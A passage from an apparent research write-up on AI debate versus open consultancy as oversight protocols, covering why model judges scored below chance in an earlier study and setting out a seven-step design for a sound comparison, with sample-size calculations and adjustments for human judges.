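A model can have a real tendency to score below chance if it prefers a quality that the researchers disliked or ignored. The original study shows a sign of this. When the models could see the question, 16 of the 19 scored below 50% on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues attribute this to models giving too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question, which the instructions told them to ignore. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 percentage points, or about three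 pairs each. The agreement among models is weaker evidence than it seems because all 19 judged the same 18 pairs. The rerun adds models but no new proposals or researchers, so any peculiarity of the original 92 pairs also affects its results.

### A design for a sound comparison

To test whether a model judge benefits more from debate than from open consultancy, researchers can plan the study in the following steps.

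1. **Choose one main comparison and the smallest difference that matters.** Five percentage points is a reasonable choice. The researchers write down the measure, the judge and the analysis before they collect the data.

2. **Run a pilot on separate questions.** It should show how often the two protocols give different results, how strongly questions from the same source resemble each other, and how much a judge's verdict varies on repetition. The researchers also use these questions to choose the best instructions for each protocol.

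3. **Calculate the number of questions.** For a paired comparison with an 80% chance of detecting a difference d, the number is roughly 7.85 × D / d², where D is the share of questions on which only one protocol leads to the right verdict. If D is 20% and d is five points, the study needs about 630 questions. The next table adds the effects of clustering and errors in the key.

| Assumptions | Questions needed |
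|---|---|
| Independent questions, perfect key | 630 |
| Three questions per source, ρ of 0.1 for the differences | 750 |
| The same, with 5% of the key wrong | 930, from 310 sources |

4. **Check the answer key before anyone sees the verdicts.** If researchers recheck only the questions on which their preferred protocol failed, they will correct the errors that hurt it and leave those that helped.

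5. **Run every protocol on every question.** The judge should see the answers in both orders and give several verdicts, which the researchers average for each question. Once the pilot shows that further verdicts add little, the rest of the budget should go to new questions from new sources.

6. **Analyse the differences by source.** The researchers subtract one protocol's result from the other's on each question and use a bootstrap that resamples whole sources. If there is more than one main comparison, they apply a Holm correction. To find out whether the result depends on the judge's instructions, they repeat the analysis with a second wording.

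7. **Publish the result for every question.** Readers can then count the disagreements, group the questions differently and combine the study with others. The researchers should also report accuracy separately for questions on which the expert was right and wrong. If the expert is right 85% of the time, only about 140 of the 930 questions show how the judge handles its errors. A study mainly concerned with false endorsements should therefore include more questions that the expert gets wrong, and weight the results to recover the overall accuracy.

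The design has to change for human judges because nobody should judge the same question twice. Researchers assign people to questions at random and have each person judge under both protocols, on different questions. They also run both protocols over the same period, since judges improve with practice. Covering 930 questions under two protocols would take 1,860 sessions, while NYU's researchers collected 413 in about seven months. For most groups, detecting a difference of ten points is a more realistic goal with human judges. Detecting a smaller one would take several laboratories using a common design and pooling their sessions.
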